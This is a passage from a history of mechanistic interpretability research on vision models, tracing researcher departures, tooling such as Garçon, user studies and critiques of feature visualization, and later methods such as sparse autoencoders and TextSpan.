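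Several colleagues left at about the same time. On 29 December, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving and planned a new project with "a handful of OpenAI colleagues". Amodei had worked on the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 and had helped set the company's research direction. OpenAI expected the new project to focus more on research than on products. It did not name the colleagues or mention interpretability or vision.

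Participants in *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, an online forum discussion, reported second-hand that Olah and Jack Clark had announced their departures on Twitter, and that Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan and Ben Mann had also left. According to LinkedIn profiles, Daniela Amodei, Nicholas Joseph and Amanda Askell followed between December and February. A technical note that Anthropic published a year later includes all of these people except Daniela Amodei among its 25 authors, so this list of departures is probably accurate.

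Of those 25 authors, only Olah had played a leading part in the vision work. Cammarata, Goh, Schubert and Voss, who wrote most of the circuits thread with him, are not on the list. There is good evidence that the team's leader moved to language models, but not that the rest of the team did. The others may have stopped for different reasons, such as losing Olah as their leader.

Even one departure could have had a large effect. Only about ten researchers were working on circuits projects in 2020, and Olah had been a principal author of nearly everything from *Feature Visualization* onwards.

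### Why Olah wanted to study the largest models

Olah thought that much larger models were practically inevitable and that they differed in kind from small ones. He gave the example of lying. Some of the largest language models gave wrong answers to questions they answered correctly when the questions were phrased differently. Researchers can't study this problem in a small model that struggles to produce coherent text.

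If the most valuable safety research requires the largest models, researchers need access to them. Olah estimated that researchers at a company that trains large models, but outside the team that trains them, might be six months to a year behind that team, because they would have to wait for special infrastructure and expert help. He estimated that an academic laboratory with a couple of GPUs might be about three years behind. He considered safety research that was always catching up "a losing game", and wanted to do safety research in the same organization that trained the models.

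He gave two further reasons. If large models turned out to be inherently dangerous, governments would need compelling evidence before agreeing to a moratorium, and he thought only people working with such models could provide it. If the models were safe, they might help with global poverty, factory farming and other existing harms.

Olah shared the concern that another company training large models could speed up a race to build them, but he thought the gain for safety research outweighed it. He gave a hypothetical example in which one company devotes 5 per cent of its effort to safety, another devotes 50 per cent, and access to the largest models makes the second company's safety research 20 times as effective. For the same total effort, the second company achieves 10 × 20 = 200 times as much safety research. Most of this advantage comes from the factor of 20, so the argument depends on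 the premise that important safety research needs the largest models.

This is an argument for studying large models, regardless of the data they process. Olah cited the work on CLIP's neurons as research that required a state-of-the-art model. But the largest models in 2021 were language models with hundreds of billions of parameters, so the argument favored studying them over a small image classifier from 2014.

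Olah did not mention failing tools as a reason. He called Microscope "wonderful" and recommended the circuits thread to newcomers. His case for large models calls for some caution, because he was a founder of a company that was hiring and had an interest in making its research sound important. But that interest would not have stopped him from complaining about Lucid.

### What he expected to carry over from vision

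Olah told 80,000 Hours that he had switched to language models "very recently". Wiblin combined several recording sessions, and in one of them he described the CLIP article of March 2021 as a couple of weeks old. Olah therefore probably switched in the first half of 2021.

Olah was optimistic that the circuits approach would work on language models. A transformer has layers of ordinary neurons, which researchers could study much as they had studied those of InceptionV1. It also has attention heads, which have no counterpart in a convolutional network, so researchers had to extend the approach to cover them. His new group had already worked out a couple of simple circuits, and he said this had seemed "quite easy". He also called the work very preliminary and himself an amateur in the field.

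In December 2021, the group published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which took the Distill thread as its inspiration. Its best-known finding is the induction head, part of a circuit that continues a sequence the model has seen before. Suppose that the name "Priya Raman" appears early in a text and the model later reaches "Priya" again:

1. In an earlier layer, one attention head has marked the position of "Raman" with the information that the previous word was "Priya".
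2. In a later layer, the induction head looks for positions with that mark and finds "Raman".
3. The induction head raises the score of "Raman" as the next word.

The researchers pursued the same aim as in the vision work, but in a different kind of network. They described an algorithm in terms of the weights between the network's parts, as they had with the curve detectors.

Olah considered size the most serious threat to the approach. The curve circuit, the largest his group had understood in detail, has about 50,000 parameters, while a language model with 100 billion has two million times as many. The curve circuit contains rotated copies of the same parts, which reduced the amount to explain about fiftyfold. Rotation doesn't apply to text, so researchers would need to find other repeated patterns in language models. Olah expected them to find some, and hoped that larger models would have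 clearer features.

### Garçon, a tool for language models

Anthropic's researchers needed new tools to study models of this size. A researcher can read and change a small model's activations from a notebook on one machine, but a large model may be split across several. In *Garcon*, a note released together with *A Mathematical Framework*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described how they dealt with this.

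Garçon loads the model on a server and lets the researcher control it from an ordinary notebook:

1. The researcher gives the server the model's location, and the server spreads the model over as many graphics processors as it needs.
2. The researcher attaches a hook to a named point inside the model.
3. The server runs the model on some text, and the hook saves or replaces the activations at that point.
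4. The researcher retrieves whatever the hook saved.

For example, a researcher can test whether neuron 123 in layer 4 matters by using the hook to set its activation to zero and comparing the model's predictions with and without that neuron.

Because the hook runs on the server, the researcher doesn't have to transfer every activation. This made it practical to collect dataset examples, as the vision researchers had done for InceptionV1, but with text instead of photographs. If a researcher runs a million passages of 1,000 tokens each, every neuron produces a billion activations, or two gigabytes at two bytes each. The hook can discard nearly all of them as it goes and keep the ten strongest.

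Garçon has only about 1,000 lines of code, although it relies on Anthropic's existing software for running large models. By the end of 2021, the interpretability team was using it for nearly all of its work, and other teams had adopted it too. Elhage and colleagues found it useful even for models that fit on one machine, because a server could keep a model loaded.

Anthropic's researchers first chose to study language models, then wrote the software they needed. Most others could not have done the same because they lacked both the models and the software to run them.

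Garçon was too closely tied to Anthropic's own code to use directly elsewhere, so the company published a description of it and offered to talk to other laboratories. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the description, later created TransformerLens, the public library for language models. Prisma's developers based their own library on TransformerLens, so vision researchers got their new toolkit through language research, more than three years after Olah left OpenAI.

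### Nanda's advice to newcomers

Nanda also wrote the guide to open problems that recommends Microscope and the Weight Explorer. In its chapter on image models, from around the start of 2023, he said it was "not obvious" whether research on image circuits was worth continuing.

His goal was to understand a human-level frontier model well enough to help align it, or make it act as people intend. He thought language models were far more likely than image models to be a core part of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. He concluded that, other things being equal, an additional researcher should work on language models. He used the same reasoning to explain why most of the field had already moved to them.

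Nanda qualified this by warning readers that his expertise was in language models and that he expected transformative AI to handle images as well as text. He distrusted predictions about which kind of model would matter most, so he wanted the field to keep studying a variety of them. He also thought that people often do their best research on whatever fascinates them.

The chapter lists more than a dozen problems for people who wanted to study image models anyway. One is to find out whether curve detectors appear suddenly during training. Another is to study vision transformers by combining the methods for image circuits and transformer circuits. Nanda hoped such work would help answer general questions, such as how much of what researchers learn about one design still applies when the field adopts another.

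He admired the earlier results, which had helped convince him that people could reverse-engineer neural networks. But he also said that "very few people worked on these questions". If so, research on image circuits was never a large field, and a few people changing subject could have ended most of it.

Nanda's account is useful evidence because he knew the field well, but he also influenced it. Students used his guide to choose projects, so his advice to prefer language models may have strengthened the trend he was describing. He also told readers not to bother learning Lucid, because it ran on TensorFlow 1, and referred them to Lucent instead. He did not treat Lucid's age as a reason to avoid image models.

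### The dispute over whether vision research was "crucial"

In *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (13 March 2024), Joseph and Nanda introduced Prisma to AI safety researchers. They pointed to new models such as Gemini and Claude 3, which process images as well as text, and argued that building up interpretability research beyond language was "crucial" for safety.

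One commenter objected to the word "crucial". The commenter wrote that studying several kinds of model was a reasonable way to spread the field's bets, but that mechanistic interpretability had not yet done anything useful for any kind. The commenter compared the argument to saying that engineers must stop studying only how to build fusion plants in the United States because many other countries will eventually need them. The commenter thought this would be odd, since nobody has a working plant yet and the main task is to show that one is possible.

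The analogy depends on the hard part being the same everywhere. Another commenter argued that progress may be easier with images, partly because image models are much smaller than language models of comparably impressive ability. There is therefore less to explain, and a smaller gap between the toy models researchers can fully analyse and the models they ultimately want to understand.

Researchers also know the correct output for some image models. An image autoencoder compresses a picture and restores it, so its ideal output is the original picture. Other networks store a three-dimensional scene, and ordinary graphics software can calculate how that scene should look from any angle. For a language model, nobody knows the ideal next-word probabilities. If a model gives "dog" a probability of 12 per cent after "She walked the", a researcher can't tell whether 15 per cent would have been better.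 This makes it hard to judge whether a small effect inside the model is an error or a useful refinement.

The same commenter suspected that the familiarity of language was holding researchers back. Researchers tend to start with a concept that already has a name, such as the indirect object in grammar, and look for the circuit that handles it. But a language model may also rely on categories that nobody has named. The commenter's made-up example was a "frobnoloid". People recognize much more in a picture than they can put into words, so anyone studying an image model has to deal with unnamed concepts from the start. Methods developed for this might also help with language models.

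One of Prisma's developers took the idea further and suggested that language might be the special case, because people have already divided the world into words for their own purposes. The developer largely accepted the first commenter's criticism and said it might change how the project was presented in future.

Another participant replied that interpretability was meant to explain models, not to achieve practical results, and that researchers had already explained in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt. The first commenter doubted this. Someone else agreed that induction heads seemed to be a big part of the explanation but was still confused about the rest.

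The replies make a good case for developing methods on image models. They don't address the objection that the methods had yet to prove useful, an objection that applied equally to language models. The commenter who favoured image models was thinking mainly of models that generate or compress pictures, so following that advice would have led researchers to work on vision models but not to return to InceptionV1.

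Informed people disagreed about whether vision research was worth doing, and that disagreement is important for explaining why the research stalled. A better library would have reduced the work involved but would not have persuaded the first commenter to give vision a higher priority.

Priorities also differed between institutions. *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability*, a post written for people close to Meta's research laboratory FAIR, says that its author was "pretty bearish" on putting language models ahead of other kinds, and that this was also FAIR's philosophy at the time. The preference for language models was therefore strongest among researchers who, like Olah and Nanda, wanted above all to make the most powerful future systems safe.

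### What the order of events supports

If the researchers left first, the tools should have worked until they left and deteriorated afterwards. Problems that drove them away would have appeared before they left.

| Question | Expected if the tools failed first | Expected if researchers left first | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the tools work when Olah left? | No, or only with difficulty | Yes | Lucid's notebooks still ran on Colab and did so for another 20 months |
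| When did Lucid's releases end? | Before he left | After he left | Three months after, but there had been none in the two years before |
| What did he study next? | Vision, with better tools | Another subject | Language models |
| Did the new subject have suitable tools? | Yes, which made it attractive | Not necessarily | No, so Anthropic built Garçon |
| Did replacements for Lucid revive the work? | Yes, at least partly | No | Lucent was available from May 2020, but no second circuits thread followed |

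Most of the table favours the view that researchers left first. The row on tools for language models is especially informative because it doesn't depend on deciding when Lucid went out of use. Researchers who left vision models because the software was poor would not normally have moved to language models, where the software didn't exist.

Lucid's archiving date doesn't help show whether researchers moved to language models first. The archiving came so late that it would support that view even if Lucid's maintainers had neglected the library long before Olah left.

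Lucid was already showing signs of neglect when Olah left. It still did not support TensorFlow 2, and OpenAI had already moved to PyTorch. The circuits thread had continued anyway, but anyone planning several more years of vision research would eventually have had to convert Lucid or replace it. Researchers would need new tools whether or not they stayed with vision, so changing subject took less extra work than it would have if Lucid had been well maintained. Olah may have left partly for this reason without thinking it worth mentioning in an interview.

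Publication dates are also misleading. The articles on curve circuits, high-low frequency detectors and branches all came out in 2021, after Olah, the group's leader, had left OpenAI. Someone counting papers would therefore think the group was still fully at work that year.

The rise of language models could also have affected the people and the tools separately. GPT-3 appeared in May 2020, seven months before the departures. It gave researchers a new subject and OpenAI a commercial product to develop, so even those who stayed may have had less time to maintain a vision library.

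The test applies mainly to Olah, because the dates and reasons for his move are the best documented. It can't explain why so few newcomers took over. A student choosing a first project in 2023 could follow Nanda's advice to prefer language models and use a maintained library to study them, but had no comparable library for vision transformers. Both the advice and the library favoured language models, and the dates don't show how much each contributed.

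## The case that the methods had reached their limits

Better software or more people would have helped vision research only if its methods could still produce answers. The circuits researchers worked neuron by neuron and relied heavily on pictures. But polysemantic neurons have no single meaning, and experiments from 2020 onwards cast doubt on how much people learn from the pictures. Researchers may therefore have had good reason to give up the approach, regardless of Lucid's condition or the appeal of language models.

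### How a polysemantic neuron breaks an explanation

The explanation of InceptionV1's car neuron works because the window and wheel detectors each respond to only one feature. This kind of explanation fails in the next layer, where the network spreads the car feature over neurons that mainly respond to dogs.

Suppose neuron A in this layer has an activation of 1 for a dog or a car, and neuron B has an activation of 1 for a dog only. A later neuron can detect cars by subtracting B from A. A car gives 1 − 0 = 1, and a dog gives 1 − 1 = 0. The network gets the right answer, but a researcher who has labelled both A and B as dog detectors would conclude from the weights that dogs both activate and suppress a car detector.

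Correcting the label for A solves this small example. In a real network, each neuron connects to hundreds of others, and the possible meanings multiply. A chain of three neurons with five meanings each has 125 possible readings.

InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects only cars, but it mixes cars with dogs in a later layer. Olah and colleagues took this as a sign that the mixing is in some sense deliberate rather than a failure to tell the two apart. They thought the mixing saves neurons. A layer with *n* neurons has room for only *n* feature directions at right angles to one another, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *n*.

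"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits", the essay that opened the circuits thread, already called polysemantic neurons a major challenge that significantly limited what the researchers could work out. It suggested two possible solutions, which were to "unfold" a network into one with a separate neuron for each feature, or to train networks that had no polysemantic neurons. None of the thread's later articles did either. The essay doesn't estimate how many neurons are polysemantic, so it is unclear how much of InceptionV1 the original approach could have explained.

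### Photographs against optimized pictures

Even a neuron with one meaning is useful to researchers only if they can find out what it means. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues at the University of Tübingen tested how well pictures made with the 2017 visualization method help people do this for InceptionV1.

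In each trial, a participant saw reference images for one neuron, usually nine that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. These were either feature visualizations or photographs from ImageNet. The participant then had to pick which of two new photographs activated the neuron strongly. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Experiment | Reference images shown | Correct with feature visualizations | Correct with photographs |
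|---|---|---|---|
| First, 10 participants | Nine strong, nine weak | 82% | 92% |
| Second, 23 participants | Nine strong, nine weak | 72% | 91% |
| Second, 23 participants | One strong | 64% | 73% |

The feature visualizations clearly helped, since participants who saw no reference images did little better than chance. But ordinary photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline, helped more, and participants answered faster and more confidently with them. People with experience of such networks did no better than lay people. Neurons that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had selected as especially interpretable were only slightly easier than randomly chosen ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

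The samples were small, but participants did better with the photographs in both experiments, and the Tübingen group later found the same result with online participants. A more serious objection is that the reference photographs resemble the photographs in the question. Many of the images that most strongly activate curve detector 3b:379 show clocks. A participant who had seen several clocks could correctly choose another clock without realizing that the neuron responds to the curve of the clock's rim.

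Borowski and colleagues acknowledged this possible advantage but replied that explanations should tell people how a network responds to natural images. That is reasonable if the goal is only to predict a neuron's response. A circuits researcher also has to know which part of the clock matters, because the weights connect the neuron to detectors for small curves, not clocks.

### Predicting the effect of a covered patch

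Feature visualizations were supposed to separate causes from mere correlates better than photographs do, as in the example of the dog's head and its fur. The Tübingen researchers tested this claim directly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021).

The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a neuron in InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a plain square over part of it. The square was 90 pixels wide and covered about a sixth of the image at the network's resolution. In one copy, they placed it where it reduced the neuron's activation most, and in the other, where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. If a neuron detects snouts, for example, someone who knows this should choose the copy in which the snout is still visible.

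The study involved 323 online participants and two of the researchers, who served as experts. The main results for the online participants come from 50 people in each of five groups:

- People who saw no reference images were right 60 per cent of the time.
- People who saw nine feature visualizations were right 67 per cent of the time, or 68 per cent according to the paper's summary.
- People who saw photographs, a mixture of photographs and feature visualizations, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch were right 66 to 67 per cent of the time.

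Some rules that require no knowledge of the neuron did almost as well. Choosing the copy in which the main object remained visible was correct 63 per cent of the time, and so was choosing the copy whose square covered the plainer area. Feature visualizations therefore improved accuracy by only about four percentage points over these rules.

This is stronger evidence against feature visualizations than the 2020 experiments provided, because it concerns what the visualizations were meant to do better. Olah and colleagues had written that feature visualizations and dataset examples together already made quite a strong argument about what a neuron detects, but in this test the two together helped no more than either one alone.

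But part of the difficulty came from the task. A square can't neatly cover a thin curve, and in some trials the two copies activated the neuron almost equally. People tended to do better when the difference was larger. They also spent only about four to nine seconds on each trial, whereas the circuits researchers could study a neuron for hours. But more familiarity with the task doesn't seem to help much. The two experts had designed it, and they scored only one to six percentage points higher than the online participants.

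### Larger and newer models

InceptionV1 was seven years old by then, and newer models might have been easier to understand. A larger network has more neurons, so several features may not need to share one neuron. Networks trained on more images also tend to make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they use more of the features people use.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, found that larger models and datasets did not make neurons easier to interpret. They compared nine models, from InceptionV1 with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million images collected from the web. The researchers used the same kind of task as in 2020, with 18 reference images and two photographs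 to choose between. They gathered more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people, covering 767 neurons, and based their main results on the 76,000 that passed quality checks.

With photographs as references, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for every model. They did slightly worse on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than on InceptionV1. Feature visualizations again helped less than photographs in every model the researchers made them for. The researchers made none for the vision transformers because there was no generally accepted way to do so.

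The 80 per cent score comes from the easiest version of the task, in which one photograph activates the neuron more than almost any other and the other activates it least. The researchers repeated the test on two models with less extreme photographs. When they took the stronger photograph from around the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very top, people did much worse, and with feature visualizations they did little better than chance. Someone who can recognize the images that activate a neuron most may therefore still know little about its weaker activations, which also affect the next layer.

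These results concern single neurons, and Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed each feature belongs to one neuron. If a model spreads its features over several neurons, people will find the neurons confusing even if the features are clear. The 2023 study is good evidence that newer models did not fix the problems with the neuron-by-neuron approach, but it can't show whether those models are hard to understand by other means.

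### Networks altered to mislead

Feature visualizations could also mislead people who read them correctly. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that someone with access to a network can change its visualizations almost at will while leaving its behaviour on photographs nearly the same.

Suppose that someone wants a neuron that responds to feathers in photographs but has a feature visualization of a doughnut. They can build it from the network's existing feather detector *F* and doughnut detector *D*:

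1. Train a small classifier *E* to output 1 for photographs and 0 for the artificial images that arise during feature visualization.
2. Calculate *B* = max(0, *D* − *kE*), where *k* is a large number.
3. Calculate *C* = max(0, *F* − *k*(1 − *E*)).
4. Use *B* + *C* as the activation of the new neuron.

Let *k* be 100. For a photograph of a feather, *E* is 1, *F* might be 8 and *D* might be 1. Then *B* is 0 and *C* is 8, so the new neuron behaves exactly like the feather detector. Feature visualization starts from noise, for which *E* is 0. If *F* is 2 and *D* is 3 for that noise, then *B* is 3 and *C* is 0. The program can now raise the activation only by making the image more like a doughnut, so it produces an image of a doughnut.

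Geirhos and colleagues did this for the whole last layer of InceptionV1, giving every category the picture that belonged to another. They could also make the network produce an image of the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell slightly, from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent, because the added classifier occasionally mistook a photograph for an artificial image.

A second method needs no classifier. Optimized images usually activate a neuron far more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers added units that stay inactive below that level. All 512 neurons in one layer of a ResNet then had nearly the same visualization, and the network's accuracy did not change.

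The circuits thread studied unaltered networks, so the altered networks matter to that work mainly as proof that a neuron can process optimized images and photographs differently. Geirhos and colleagues looked for a similar difference in an unaltered InceptionV1. They made optimized images for its output categories, ran them back through the network, and compared the activations in each layer with those for photographs of the same category. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same category, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories.

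The similarity between optimized images and photographs of the same class was close to 0 throughout the first two-thirds of the network. There, an optimized picture of a cat resembled a photograph of a cat no more than a photograph of an aeroplane would. The similarity rose only in the last third. The researchers concluded that feature visualizations do not explain how a network processes natural images.

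That conclusion is broader than the test, which covers only output categories, separated from the pixels by the whole network. The circuits thread mostly concerned neurons in the first few layers, where there is much less room for a picture to take a different path. Geirhos and colleagues accept that some difference in the early layers is unsurprising, because optimized pictures have unusual colours and textures. But they expected the middle layers to match because these are supposed to detect parts of objects, and the mismatch there is harder to dismiss.

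### What the proof rules out

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing only which images activate an unknown neuron most and least cannot guarantee a reliable account of how it behaves. For example, two neurons might compute 0.9*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂ and 0.1*x*₁ + 0.9*x*₂ from an image with two pixels, whose values *x*₁ and *x*₂ range from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Both neurons reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both are black, so their feature visualizations are identical. But when the first pixel is white and the second is black, the first neuron's activation is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1.

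Someone who knows only the highest and lowest activations can guess the midpoint for any new image and never be wrong by more than half the range. The proof shows that for neural networks in general, including trained ones, no way of interpreting the two extreme images can guarantee a smaller error, or even a correct answer to whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Such guarantees require strong additional knowledge, for example that the activation is a linear function of a single number.

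The proof shows that no technique that relies only on finding a neuron's most and least activating images can guarantee an accurate picture of how the neuron behaves, however good the images look. For any neuron, there is another possible neuron with the same extremes and very different behaviour. Training may seldom produce such a neuron, so the proof does not establish that the images usually mislead.

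The proof also assumes that the researcher has no other evidence. Weights, drawn test images and photographs with moderate activations all provide information that the extremes lack. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using feature visualizations to explore a network and form hypotheses, but not to confirm them. They also recommend combining the visualizations with dataset examples, although they warn that someone could manipulate the examples too.

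### Evidence beyond the pictures

The circuits researchers could reply that they had already followed this advice. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that curve detectors detect curves, and feature visualization was only one of them. Three of the others were based on the circuit itself, including the test with handwritten weights.

They also disagreed that user studies are the best test of this kind of research. They wanted to know whether particular statements about a network were true, while a user study measures whether a method helps people. A crowd worker's mistake about a covered patch does not make the account of the curve circuit false. They argued that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights.

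This is a good defence of the thread's best results, but those cover very few neurons. The researchers said that some of their tests, such as drawing artificial examples, took much more effort for complex features like dog heads. To get through 10,000 neurons, they needed a quick way to tell what most of the neurons did, and the experiments with people suggest that pictures were less reliable for this than the researchers had hoped. The approach could still produce careful studies of individual circuits, but it looked much less likely to explain a whole network.

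### Better pictures for deeper models

Some of the problems with feature visualization turned out to be fixable. The 2017 method worked well on InceptionV1 but produced noisy, unreadable images for many newer networks, including vision transformers, no matter how many random transformations researchers applied. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) compared images the method produced for a vision transformer with ordinary photographs. The optimized images contained far too much fine detail, even though the method was designed to favour broad structure.

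Their remedy, called MACO, changes what the program may adjust. Every wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its light and dark bands fall. MACO fixes all the magnitudes at their average in real photographs and optimizes only the phases. The image is

*x* = *F*⁻¹(*r* · *e*^(*iφ*))

where *r* stands for the fixed magnitudes, *φ* for the adjustable phases, and *F*⁻¹ for the step that turns waves back into pixels. If a fine wave has a strength of 2 in the average photograph, it keeps that strength throughout. The program can move its bands to form the edge of a fin, but can't strengthen the wave until it drowns out everything else.

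People recognize objects mainly from the phases, so optimizing only the phases can still turn noise into a recognizable shark. This halves the number of values to optimize, and the method needs only two kinds of random change, cropping and added noise. Fel and colleagues used it to make pictures for the outputs and intermediate layers of vision transformers. They also published a website covering all 1,000 ImageNet categories, but its pictures show concepts in a ResNet, which may each involve many neurons, rather than individual neurons.

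The earlier failure on deep networks helps explain why ports of Lucid did not revive the research. Lucent and Luna made the 2017 method available in other frameworks, but using it on a vision transformer would probably have produced noise, so researchers also needed a new method.

MACO did not remove the other limits. It still searches for the most activating image, so the proof by Geirhos and colleagues applies to it. A polysemantic neuron also still has several meanings, however clear the picture of it is. To separate those meanings, researchers had to replace neurons as the units of explanation, as they did with the features found by sparse autoencoders.

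### Sharkey's waves

In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), the interpretability researcher Lee Sharkey describes this change as the end of one wave of research and the beginning of another. Sharkey helped introduce sparse dictionary learning, a family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, to the study of language models. He borrows from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who argued that scientists work within a shared set of ideas until they meet too many problems those ideas can't solve. A crisis follows, and researchers eventually agree on a new set.

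In Sharkey's account, the first wave lasted from about 2012 to 2021. Many people doubted that neural networks had any understandable internal structure, so documenting some was a contribution in itself. The circuits thread came near the end of this wave. Polysemantic neurons then caused a crisis. Researchers had noticed these neurons by 2016, and Olah drew attention to the problem in 2018, but Sharkey sees little concrete progress on it until *Toy Models of Superposition* in 2022. That paper and sparse dictionary learning began the second wave.

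Neuroscientists had faced a similar problem earlier. They had observed brain cells with several unrelated responses perhaps as early as 1998, and had used sparse coding, a forerunner of sparse autoencoders, since the 1990s. Sharkey thinks the first wave of researchers struggled partly because they didn't adopt these ideas. If so, the limit came from explaining networks one neuron at a time, and at least some of the ideas needed to overcome it were already available.

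By 2025, Sharkey believed the second wave was in a crisis of its own. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* lists several unsolved problems. For example, small dictionaries miss features, while larger ones split features into ever finer pieces. Attempts to use the features for practical tasks had also produced mixed results.

Sharkey calls his account "vague and handwavy" and partly subjective. He was working on a possible successor to the existing methods, which breaks down a network's weights instead of its activations, so he had an interest in finding them inadequate. In a comment, Adam Shai questioned whether this approach differed as much from the second wave as Sharkey's description implied. Sharkey replied that he had not called it a new wave, and that it would naturally resemble the ideas it was meant to improve. The boundaries between waves are therefore debatable, but his description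 of the first crisis fits what the circuits researchers wrote about polysemantic neurons.

### A change of method or a change of subject

The dates make it unlikely that published criticism of the pictures drove Olah away from vision. Only the study by Borowski and colleagues appeared before he left OpenAI in December 2020, and only two months before. He probably knew of it, since Borowski and colleagues thank him in the acknowledgements for clarifications through the Distill Slack. But he still recommended the circuits thread and Microscope in 2021. The test with covered patches appeared that June, after he had moved to language models. *Don't trust your eyes*, MACO and the comparison of nine models followed in the summer of 2023.

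Polysemantic neurons are a more plausible reason because the group had known about them for years. But the group still started the thread in 2020 and published some of its best results, such as those on CLIP, in early 2021. The approach was still producing results when Olah moved, although none solved the problem of polysemantic neurons.

Moving to language models didn't avoid the problem of polysemantic neurons, because language models have them too. Olah's new group studied superposition in language models, and sparse autoencoders became known through work on those models. Text was also less suitable for feature visualization, because a program can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't change one word slightly into another. Researchers who wanted better feature visualizations therefore had no reason to switch to language.

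Language models did offer one way around the difficulty, because researchers can describe an induction head without interpreting any neurons. The group could therefore make progress on circuits before solving the problem of polysemantic neurons. But this advantage comes from attention heads, which vision transformers also have, so researchers could have made the same change of method and kept studying images.

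The limits of the methods more convincingly explain why few newcomers continued the neuron-by-neuron work after 2021. By the middle of that year, two studies had found that the pictures did no better than ordinary photographs. Researchers also knew that many neurons had no single meaning, and they had no established method for separating the meanings until 2023. These were good reasons to avoid a second circuits thread on InceptionV1, but the lack of such a method also held back work on language-model neurons.

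## The case that vision interpretability did not stall

Missing tools, departing researchers and exhausted methods would each explain a stall in vision interpretability, but there may have been no stall to explain. The answer depends on which of three kinds of research had declined:

- Neuron-by-neuron study of InceptionV1. The circuits thread was the main work of this kind, and little followed it for three years.
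- Vision research within the AI safety community, meaning people who study models mainly to make powerful future systems safe. Most of them chose language models.
- Interpretability of vision models at large, which includes university groups in computer vision, many of them with no ties to AI safety. These groups kept publishing.

*Mechanistic?* (2024), a history of the term "mechanistic interpretability", supports the distinction between the community that formed around the term and the subject of vision interpretability. When Olah introduced the term in 2020, machine learning mostly meant image classification. At ICML, one of the field's largest conferences, over three times as many papers that year cited CVPR, the main computer vision conference, as cited any of the main language-processing conferences. The mechanistic interpretability community later "didn't stay in computer vision",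 but computer vision already had its own researchers, who had no reason to leave with it.

### Describing CLIP's attention heads in words

Some academic work after 2021 automated what visitors to Microscope had done by eye. In 2022, Hernandez and colleagues published a method that generates a written description of the image regions where a neuron is active. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) described attention heads instead of neurons.

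CLIP turns an image and a caption into lists of numbers of the same length, and training makes the two lists similar if the caption fits the image. A sentence therefore corresponds to a direction in the same space as the image. In a vision transformer, the image's list is also a sum of contributions from the model's layers, so researchers have been able to compare each contribution directly with sentences.

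Gandelsman and his colleagues at Berkeley first tested which contributions matter. They replaced a contribution with its average over many photographs, which removed its information about the particular image. Doing this for all the layers of ordinary neurons at once lowered accuracy on ImageNet by only one to three percentage points in the three models they tested. Replacing the contributions of all but the last four attention layers also made little difference. In ViT-L, a large vision transformer, this left 64 attention heads to explain.

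Their program, TextSpan, describes a head in four steps:

1. Run many images through the model and record what the head contributes for each one.
2. Compare the contributions with a large pool of descriptions written by ChatGPT, and choose the description whose match varies most from image to image.
3. Remove that description's direction from the contributions and from all the other descriptions.
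4. Repeat the second and third steps to find the next description.

Suppose a head contributes (3, 1), (−3, 1), (3, −1) and (−3, −1) for four images. The direction for "a circle" is (1, 0), for "a red photo" (0, 1) and for "a red ball" (0.8, 0.6). The matches with "a circle" are 3, −3, 3 and −3, with a variance of 9. The variance is 6.12 for "a red ball" and 1 for "a red photo", so the program chooses "a circle" first. Without the third step, "a red ball" would come next, although it largely repeats the circle. After the program removes the circle's direction, the variance for "a red ball" falls to 0.36, and "a red photo" comes second.

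Some heads had a clear speciality. The top descriptions for one were a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval. Another responded to the number of things in the picture. A third head's descriptions included "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea" and others naming Arizona, Alberta, Rio de Janeiro and Cyprus. Goh and colleagues had failed to find a neuron that explained how CLIP recognizes San Francisco. The Berkeley group studied other versions of CLIP, so it did not solve that case, but its result suggests that attention heads are a better place than neurons to look for knowledge of locations.

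The group then used the descriptions to correct an error. In the Waterbirds test set, the background can mislead a classifier, for instance when a seabird appears in front of a forest. Removing the heads that dealt with the misleading cue raised accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background from 48 to 73 per cent.

The method measures only what a head adds directly to the final result, so it misses the effect an early layer has through later layers that use its output. It also can't produce a description that is missing from the pool, and it needs a model that places images and text in the same space. *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models*, a review, reports that Balasubramanian and colleagues later adapted the method to other vision transformers. Despite its limits, the method gave a substantial result about the inside of a vision model two and a half years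 after the circuits thread ended, and it didn't require Lucid or any feature visualization.

### Gorton's return to InceptionV1

The neuron-by-neuron study of InceptionV1 stopped, but in 2024 Gorton applied sparse autoencoders to the network and presented the work at an ICML workshop on mechanistic interpretability.

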